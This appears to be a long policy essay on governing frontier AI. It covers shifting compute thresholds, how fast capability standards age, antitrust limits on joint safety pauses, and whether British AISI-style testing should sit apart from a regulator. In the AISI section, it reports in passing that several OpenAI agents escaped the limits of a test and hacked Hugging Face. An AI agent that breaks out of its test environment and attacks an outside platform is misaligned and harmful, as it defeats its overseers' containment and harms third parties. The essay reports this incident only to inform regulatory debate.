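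But the NTSB can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, and it can refuse. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the board recommended measures to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA issued its main rule on this in 2008.

A twelve-year delay would be too long for an AI regulator. Still, a small investigative board would be useful after a serious incident if it could demand evidence from both the developer and the regulator and publish its findings. It would not need to write standards or grant licences. With such a board in place, one agency could keep both of those jobs and use mixed teams, because the board could expose a mistake that the teams had made together.

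### Who should own the coverage threshold?

The coverage threshold determines which developers the rules apply to. The licensing office has an interest in where it is set, since a higher threshold means fewer cases to handle and a lower one may justify a bigger budget. Congress has no such interest but would probably revise the threshold too slowly.

Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10^25. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would not cover the new model, although it was as capable as one the law had covered.

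ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and, with CAISI's help, eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. This seems better than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which officials could only raise. But the blueprint does not provide for revising its second condition, $100 million a year in training costs. If a developer's costs fell below that amount, lowering the computing threshold would not bring it back under the rules.

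The standards office is probably the best one to set the threshold, because it already has to follow what models can do. Congress could set upper and lower limits, and the office could raise or lower the threshold within them, publishing its reasons. The licensing office could comment on the workload but would not decide the threshold.

### How fast would a standard go out of date?

METR, which tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon for software tasks starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

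The horizon would then grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) over a standards cycle of T months. In a two-year cycle, it would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6), a roughly hundredfold increase.

| Time between revisions | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Horizon at the end, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |
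| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

After two years, models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person well over a year of full-time work. A model with a horizon a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous, and progress may be slower or faster than assumed. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years. Over that period, the same formula gives a factor of about a billion, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it that far.

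Even over short periods, though, models could improve faster than a regulator can make rules. Suppose the office required extra safeguards for models with a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach that level in about two months. An American agency often needs more than a year to make a binding rule, so the threshold could be out of date long before it took effect.

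ARI worries that automated AI research could make this worse by speeding up progress in every area of risk at once. Its quarterly reports on such automation are meant to give the regulator some warning before the next revision of the standards. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. They would also require the standards body to revise its methods regularly and to state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is provisional.

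Revising different parts of the standard at different speeds would also help. Congress could name the risks, the office could set thresholds by formal rule, and its engineers could update the recommended tests every few months. Under American law, these recommendations would not bind developers on their own, so the formal rule would need to require a current and credible test without naming one. The office could also start a revision whenever most new models passed a test, regardless of the schedule.

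Licensing staff would dislike rules that could change during an application. A reasonable compromise would let developers finish under the test in force when they applied, unless a new test had revealed a specific danger in their model.

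## Should the safety regulator also watch competition?

Tests, audits and licence reviews require money and time from developers, and small developers can usually spare less of both. A safety regulator therefore affects competition even if its statute contains nothing about it. Competition authorities already watch AI markets, but most of the American bills would give them no say in how a safety agency designs its rules.

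### What the competition authorities have found

Competition authorities examine mergers, access to chips and data centres, and partnerships between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them computing power. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained financial stakes and some rights to be consulted, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for developers to switch to another cloud, leave rival developers short of computing power, and give the investors access to sensitive information.

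Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, worries more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction than about a lack of competition among model developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These releases are good evidence that existing developers compete with each other but weaker evidence that a newcomer could join them, although Ferguson also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling.

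Some deals never reach the merger office because a large company can hire a start-up's staff and take over its key assets without buying the company. Newman (2025) reported in *AI companies' practice of selling off staff and IP draws scrutiny* that this practice was already worrying the FTC. By June 2026 Ferguson was complaining that parties to some deals believed they didn't have to notify the FTC, according to MLex (2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has taken a broader view of its powers. In 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, as a merger, but then cleared the deal.

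The British authority also studied cloud computing, and found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending and that few customers ever switched. That November the European Commission began examining whether the same two companies' cloud services should come under its rules for "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. In December it opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Authorities in all three places thus seem more concerned about the companies that control what developers need to build models and reach customers than about the number of models.

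### A $10 million licence

Suppose getting a licence costs every developer $10 million in tests, audits and legal work. That is 10 per cent of the budget for a company that spends $100 million on training, and 0.5 per cent for one that spends $2 billion. The smaller company's burden is twenty times heavier relative to its budget, even though the regulator treats both companies the same.

The established company might welcome such a rule. The R Street Institute, whose case against an AI agency includes this point about rivals' costs, adds that a regulator and the industry it oversees both dislike being disrupted by newcomers. It expects licensing to hold back open-source models in particular. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently harm his competitors. But knowing whether a company is selfish or sincere is not much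 help in judging whether the rule it proposes is good or would ruin its rivals.

Nobody has yet run a licensing system for frontier models, so there is no direct evidence of how large the effect would be. The EU's privacy law is a partial parallel. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They mostly dropped the smaller ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. So the fear is reasonable, though the damage may not last everywhere.

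### Three ways to protect smaller developers

Legislators can exempt small companies, scale the duties to a company's size, or use public money to pay for the tests. The next table shows how the last two options would affect the hypothetical companies if tests make up $8 million of the $10 million cost.

| Rule | Cost to the company with a $100 million budget | Cost to the company with a $2 billion budget |
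|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $10 million | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (0.5%) |
| Everyone pays 0.5% of the training budget | $0.5 million (0.5%) | $10 million (0.5%) |
| The public pays for the tests | $2 million (2%) | $2 million (0.1%) |

A high threshold is the simplest protection. The June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would cover only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The smaller company in the example would probably be exempt under that draft, but it would be right at the threshold in ARI's blueprint, whose rules start at $100 million of annual training costs.

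Thresholds work well if only rich companies can build dangerous models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a better one, is making that doubtful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that, according to the White House science adviser, the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. An American start-up could use the same technique on a modest budget. Also, because obligations rise sharply at a threshold, a company about to cross one may prefer to sell itself to a large company that already has a compliance department. In that case, the exemption for small firms would have made the market more concentrated.

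Scaling safety duties to a company's size avoids a sudden increase at a threshold, but a proper test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs about the same whatever the size of the company that built it. If the test costs $10 million and a smaller company pays only $500,000, either someone else has to pay the remaining $9.5 million or the company does a worse test.

Public testing fills that gap. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a public registry of approved open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), tested at public expense. CAISI's voluntary testing could be a starting point, but a testing body with a small staff may well test the most famous companies' models first, leaving start-ups to wait indefinitely for their free tests.

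Waiting for a safety review could cost a smaller company more than the test itself. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill by Senators Romney and Reed, directed the government not to bar new entrants, yet it allowed 90 days for a review before deployment. A developer that failed could ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 more days to decide. If the smaller company spends $5 million a month on staff and rent, the first review costs it $15 million, and all three stages cost $45 million. A larger company also loses money while it waits, but it can rely on income from its existing products. The bill named eight agencies that the new office had to work with, and neither the FTC nor the Justice Department was among them.

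The best protection is probably public testing with firm deadlines, and extra staff for first-time applicants. A high revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork and regular audits, but much less sense for a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### When rivals want to slow down together

Competition can also make companies less careful. A developer that spends three more months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so both might prefer an agreement to wait. But US antitrust law forbids most agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell.

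Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in developing or releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

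Felstead uses a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each company signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, and highest if the companies sign a formal contract to stop. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

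Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

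Sharing findings is less risky than pausing, but lawyers discourage it too. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, as quoted in a Just Security article. People who helped with the exemption bill now before Congress wrote the article, so they have reason to emphasise the problem, but they acknowledge that rivalry between the companies is another obstacle. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, sees more freedom in the present law. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

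### September 2026

The issue became practical on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Altman added that the work could begin without an exemption.

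Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. The subscribers argued that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They did not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation.

Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, since rivals can share an opinion without promising each other anything. OpenAI's head of policy said that the top developers had already been working together for several weeks, which may help the plaintiffs more. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he described the work as prioritising safety. Much would depend on whether the developers had discussed release dates.

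The companies found little support in Washington. Senator Hawley, who wants strict rules for AI, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request an attempt to build a barrier against competitors.

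### What the exemption bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July, with a companion in the House. Earlier in the year, senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The July bill is modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. Before that law, companies were afraid to warn each other about hackers. A reassuring statement from the antitrust agencies in 2014 was not enough, because it could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

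The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other to reduce six kinds of risk, including weapons, loss of control over a model and theft by a hostile country. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of models if they first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, though an "insubstantial part" of their conduct could serve other purposes.

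That test is demanding, perhaps too demanding. A company that is behind its competitors always gains something from a pause, so a plaintiff could nearly always point to a second motive.

The bill's safeguards are much weaker before anyone sues. The companies would need only to give notice and could start the delay the same day. The bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last, and it keeps the notice secret from the public. Its explicit ban on fixing prices and dividing up markets covers information sharing but not joint delays. If the companies proved their good purpose, the Attorney General could get an injunction only by showing that the delay was likely to increase the risks overall, not just that it hurt customers.

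Sending the notice to antitrust lawyers is also odd, because they would have nobody on staff to judge a claim that, for example, a model was close to improving itself without human help. The bill allows officials to use the notice only for injunction cases, so it isn't clear that they could send it to CAISI.

### Defense Production Act agreements

The government can already protect some cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. A federal official sponsors a "voluntary agreement" among companies, and the Attorney General must find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The Energy Department has such a consortium, described in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act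 Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*. Thomas suggests that the President could use the same power to set up an early version of a self-regulatory organisation for AI.

This route has better safeguards than the exemption bill because officials approve the agreement in advance. But Congress wrote the law mainly to help the country produce what it needs for defence, and a court might question whether the law covers an agreement to produce less. The route also depends on an administration that wants to use it, and the current one has dismissed the companies' request.

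### Is the fear of a cartel justified?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. That suspicion has precedent. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

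A European case more closely resembles an AI slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had met for legitimate technical discussions. Their agreement slowed the development of a technology that would have protected the public. AI developers could do the same if they agreed on how much safety testing was enough.

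Experts asked by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One objected to having the agencies weigh lost competition against safety at all, because that would be "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Guidance would be useful, since the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. It would probably be enough to let companies share technical warnings, although it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

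A joint pause needs firmer legal backing. Felstead observes that if a statute required developers to stop at a defined point, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. This is a good reason to let a safety regulator order pauses. It could hear evidence from every developer with a similar model and then order them all to wait, so the companies would not need to negotiate the length of the pause with each other.

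### Is it safer to have fewer developers?

A safety regulator may come to like a concentrated industry. If it has 60 examiners, it can assign 30 to each of two developers but only six to each of ten. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, with two developers and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with ten. These figures are invented, and the assumption that each developer's risk stays at 2 per cent regardless of how many there are is doubtful, because two comfortable companies might take fewer risks than ten desperate ones, or might become careless.

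The calculation suits disasters that don't depend on market share, such as the theft of a model that can design a pathogen. It is misleading for failures that do more harm the more customers a model has. If half the country's hospitals use one model, a hidden flaw or sudden shutdown affects all of them at once, whereas with ten suppliers most hospitals would carry on. The regulator would also find it harder to withdraw a model that so many people depended on. Europe's top antitrust enforcer has argued for more rivals, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

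Britain faced a similar choice in banking. In October 2008 the government let Lloyds TSB take over the failing bank HBOS to protect financial stability, overriding the competition authority's concerns. The merged bank then needed about £20 billion of public money. The takeover may still have prevented something worse, but it left Britain with a larger bank that was still impossible to close.

A safety agency that could approve mergers might therefore approve too many. It should be able to warn the competition authority that a merger would put two dangerous models behind one weak security system, but the competition authority should decide whether to approve it.

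### The nuclear regulator's antitrust review

American nuclear licensing is the closest precedent for giving a safety regulator competition work. Small municipal and cooperative utilities feared that large private ones would keep cheap nuclear power for themselves, after taxpayers had paid for much of the research. In December 1970 Congress required an antitrust review of applications for commercial reactors. The Attorney General advised whether a licence would create or maintain a situation "inconsistent with the antitrust laws". The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could then hold a hearing and refuse the licence or attach conditions.

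Most applications never reached a contested hearing, because the Attorney General saw no need for one or the utility agreed to conditions first. Only a handful of cases led to a full decision. In one, the NRC made Alabama Power offer a local cooperative part-ownership of its Farley plant. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1982, ten years after the plant received its construction permit. The review therefore had some influence, mainly through settlements, but was very slow when a company contested it.

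It also relied on a forecast that proved wrong. Utilities in Ohio later asked the NRC to suspend the antitrust conditions on their licences, because nuclear power had cost more than the alternatives. The NRC refused, and a court upheld the refusal in 1995.

By then the review served little purpose. No reactor ordered since 1978 had been built. Other agencies also had better tools, including advance notice of mergers from 1976 and a 1996 federal rule that opened transmission lines to competitors. The NRC thought the review duplicated other agencies' work and asked Congress to end it. Congress did so for new applications in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

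An AI regulator might repeat this experience faster. Licensing is a good time to impose conditions because the applicant badly wants the licence. But a safety agency that reviews competition only when a company applies will miss most of what happens afterwards, and an AI market can change completely during a hearing of a few months.

### Competition as a secondary objective

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers for safety, has had a milder competition duty since 2014. Its main objectives are the soundness of firms and the protection of insurance policyholders, but it must pursue them in a way that helps competition as far as reasonably possible. It can't accept a less safe banking system to get a more competitive one, but if two rules are equally safe, it should prefer the one that is easier for new firms to meet. It has since opened a unit with the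 Financial Conduct Authority to guide new banks through licensing, and designed simpler rules for small banks.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how financial firms treat customers, has competition as one of its main objectives and can enforce competition law. In 2023 Parliament gave it and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective to support growth and the international competitiveness of the British economy. Giving an AI regulator that objective would be riskier than giving it a competition objective, since it could create pressure to be lenient with national champions.

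In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have made a single new commission responsible for competition, privacy and national security on large online platforms. The commission's licensing office would have licensed only dominant platforms, which could have lost their licences for repeated and serious misconduct. Congress did not pass the bill.

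Such a licence could hardly keep small rivals out, because it would apply only to companies that already dominated the market. That would also make it a poor safety licence, because a small developer with a dangerous model would not need one. The British duty suits an AI regulator better. It would make officials look for the cheaper of two equally good tests, although it would not help when the only good test is expensive.

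### An internal office, a duty to consult, or separation

| Arrangement | Who assesses the effect on competition | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition office inside the safety regulator | The regulator's own economists | They see costs and complaints from newcomers early | They duplicate the competition authority's work and are easy to overrule |
| Duty to consult | The competition authority, before the safety regulator decides | It uses existing expertise and powers | The advice may come late or have no effect |
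| Full separation | The competition authority, usually after a rule is in force | Each body has a clear goal | Problems that involve both goals may wait for years |

An internal competition office would be neglected, as the multitask theory predicts, because nobody can count the start-ups that a rule discouraged. It would also need people who can define a market and analyse a merger, and the FTC already has them. Full separation, which is roughly what the United States has now, is slow. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. A licensing rule could drive out several small developers before anyone brought a case.

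A duty to consult seems the best of the three. The nuclear review worked partly this way, and its worst problem was the long hearings that followed the advice. An AI law could leave out those hearings. If the regulator planned the $10 million requirement, it would send the draft to the FTC, which would have perhaps 30 days to estimate the effect on developers of different sizes and suggest a cheaper design. The regulator could reject the suggestion but would have to publish its reasons. It could not delay emergency orders for this consultation, so the FTC would comment on them afterwards.

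A joint pause by AI companies should require approval from both the safety regulator and the competition authority. The safety regulator is better placed to judge whether the danger is real, and the competition authority to notice if the companies have also agreed on terms the pause doesn't require, such as prices or who gets which customers. The pause should also have a published end date and apply to any newcomer with a similar model, so that the companies that asked for it can't use the time to shut others out.

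## Should the research and testing arm be separate from enforcement?

Before a regulator approves or orders a pause, somebody has to find out whether the danger is real. A legislature can give that work to an office inside the regulator, alongside the people who issue orders and fines, or to a separate institute that only measures and advises. Britain has had a separate institute since 2023 but no regulator for frontier AI, so its experience shows fairly well how much testers can do without legal power.

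### What the research arm does

The research arm tests individual models and does governance research, including forecasts of what models will soon be able to do. Testing one model addresses a narrow question, such as whether that model can break into a hospital's network once someone has bypassed its safeguards. The result is useful mainly to the developer and whoever decides on the release, and it may be out of date in a few months.

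Governance research covers the whole industry over several years, and it needs data that no single developer has. Suppose a new law requires developers to report serious incidents, and the number of reports rises from 10 a year to 30. Models may have become more dangerous, or developers may be reporting incidents they would previously have kept quiet about. If independent researchers also kept a list of incidents, a researcher could tell the difference using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations, which would estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between the two lists.

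| | Developers reported | Independent researchers found | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 10 | 12 | 3 | 10 × 12 ÷ 3 = 40 |
| Year after the law | 30 | 12 | 10 | 30 × 12 ÷ 10 = 36 |

In the first year, developers reported only a quarter of the incidents the researchers knew about, so the true total was probably about four times the number of reports. Incidents therefore fell slightly while reports tripled. The estimate depends on the developers' and researchers' lists being independent. A famous incident is likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

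A busy testing team will tend to put off studying the rules because, unlike testing a model before release, that work has no deadline. This is a reason to give governance research its own staff, whether or not testing is separate from enforcement.

### Do voluntary testers see more?

A developer can give testers much more than a law is likely to require, such as a version of the model without safeguards, several days of its engineers' time, and the engineers' own suspicions about where the model will fail. It has more reason to do this when the results cannot lead to a fine, but it can also refuse if the help is voluntary.

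Voluntary testing is probably weakest where it matters most, because a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have two serious flaws in their new models. A voluntary institute tests the four that agree and, because they are open with it, finds 80 per cent of their flaws, or 6.4 on average. An agency with legal powers tests all five but gets less help and finds 60 per cent, or 6, which is nearly as many. If the developer that refused has six of the ten flaws, however, the institute finds only 3.2 on average, while the agency still finds 6.

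There is little direct evidence on how much compulsion would reduce candour in AI. The EU's AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026. Aviation offers an older comparison. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing anything, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days.

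The scheme has collected a huge number of reports, which suggests that people tell a separate body more. But pilots also get protection from penalties, so the separation cannot explain all of the reports. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, which the authorities investigate with full legal powers.

### AISI's first three years

The British government set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls it highly effective. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free evaluation software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

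AISI had trouble getting access to models from the start. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee raised concerns that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused, since they had agreed to such testing at an international summit six months earlier. According to WiredGov, the committee also thought testing was especially important for AI because nobody may be able to follow a model's reasoning.

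Labour came to power that July, having promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, its first technology secretary, planned to "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Press reports in 2025 described a short bill that would have gone further and made companies hand over large models for AISI to test. AISI could then have run tests the companies had never thought of, rather than only using their data to check the tests they had already done. Ministers shelved the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration and to avoid putting off AI companies.

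The question came back in the summer of 2026, after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan was non-committal when another committee asked about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

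The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Nobody had broken a law or contract, because AISI had no right to the models.

A British statute might not have prevented this. It would have given developers a legal reason to turn down the White House, but they could have avoided the duty by keeping the model out of Britain. Most of them are American, and their own government has more ways to pressure them. A statutory right of access would help more in the ordinary case, where a developer finds testing inconvenient and no foreign government is involved.

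### "Guardrails for growth"

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left because of safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Even if AISI has complete access, finds a serious danger and explains it clearly, the company can still release the model.

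The committee lists ten gaps in British law. For example, the law does not define acceptable risk, require independent checks on companies' safety claims, regulate models that developers use internally, or give anyone the power to stop a release. Giving AISI more staff would do little about most of these gaps, because its scientists cannot require incident reports or protect whistleblowers.

The committee wants AISI to remain an adviser, while a separate regulator gets the power to pause training and stop releases. The committee's principle is that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. AISI's scientists may be able to estimate that a model gives an amateur a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen, but they have no special authority to say whether that chance is too high.

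Others would turn AISI into the regulator. ControlAI has proposed this for Britain, with AISI enforcing safety standards under the science ministry, and a PoliticsHome article also argues for giving it regulatory powers. This would probably be the fastest way to get a regulator that understands the technology, since the experts already work at AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It says a new frontier regulator may eventually be needed, and mentions giving ministers interim powers while the science of testing matures.

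A practical argument for the committee's plan is that AISI also serves other regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI and that no single body coordinates them. A minister told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had built up expertise in the public sector, "not least through the AI Security Institute", so that it could regulate quickly when something went wrong. If AISI also had to process licences, the communications and medicines regulators would probably have to wait longer for its help.

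AISI could still face conflicts of interest if it were independent of enforcement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that AISI would need a wider mandate to do this. If it helped to promote those firms, it would find it harder to tell ministers that the firms' audits were poor.

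### The government's response so far

Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. The closest the government has come to replying was on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to senior MPs from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI believed, with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. It also said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

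Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), offers AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation and asks them to be transparent. It includes no new regulator or legal right of access. So the government has accepted much of the committee's diagnosis but, for now, kept the voluntary system.

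The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would go along with them. In the transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he complains that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the companies were worried too and wanted governments to step in.

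The letter shows that an adviser without powers can have a lot of influence, at least when a prime minister wants to listen. But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to. CAISI, its American counterpart, had stopped publishing its research by then. A research body needs a legal right to publish to warn the public about a risk that ministers would rather not discuss.

Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has done something similar since the late 1970s by stationing inspectors at power plants. These inspectors see things a visitor would miss, but they could become too close to the plant's staff, so the NRC limits how long each can stay at one plant.

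### The nuclear regulator's own research office

The NRC also has a research office, which Congress created in the same 1974 law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. Under that commission, the division that developed new reactors had controlled much of the safety research. Scientists at the commission's laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work if a large pipe broke. Some of them testified at public hearings in 1972 and 1973 that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. The commission then moved safety research out of the reactor development division.

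The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a research office so that it can check what companies tell it. In a series of experiments in Idaho, researchers let cooling water escape from a small test reactor to see whether the emergency system would protect the fuel. The results, with other work, showed that the 1974 rules were more cautious than necessary, and in 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations. An AI regulator would need similar research, which can also show that a rule is too strict.

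The office's early history is less encouraging. In 1975 the NRC published a large study of reactor accidents, which the Atomic Energy Commission had begun. Its summary compared the danger to the public from reactors with the danger from meteorites. An outside review in 1978 found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The study's details were more useful, because they showed that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

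The agency's research helped it reassure the public, but the most important warning from that research had little effect on its rules, even though the researchers and regulators worked in the same agency. The NRC's licensing offices also request much of the research office's work, and a similar arrangement left the FDA's drug safety office answering other people's questions. An AI regulator with an internal research office should let that office choose part of its own programme and should pay outsiders to review the office's most reassuring findings.

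### Splitting CAISI

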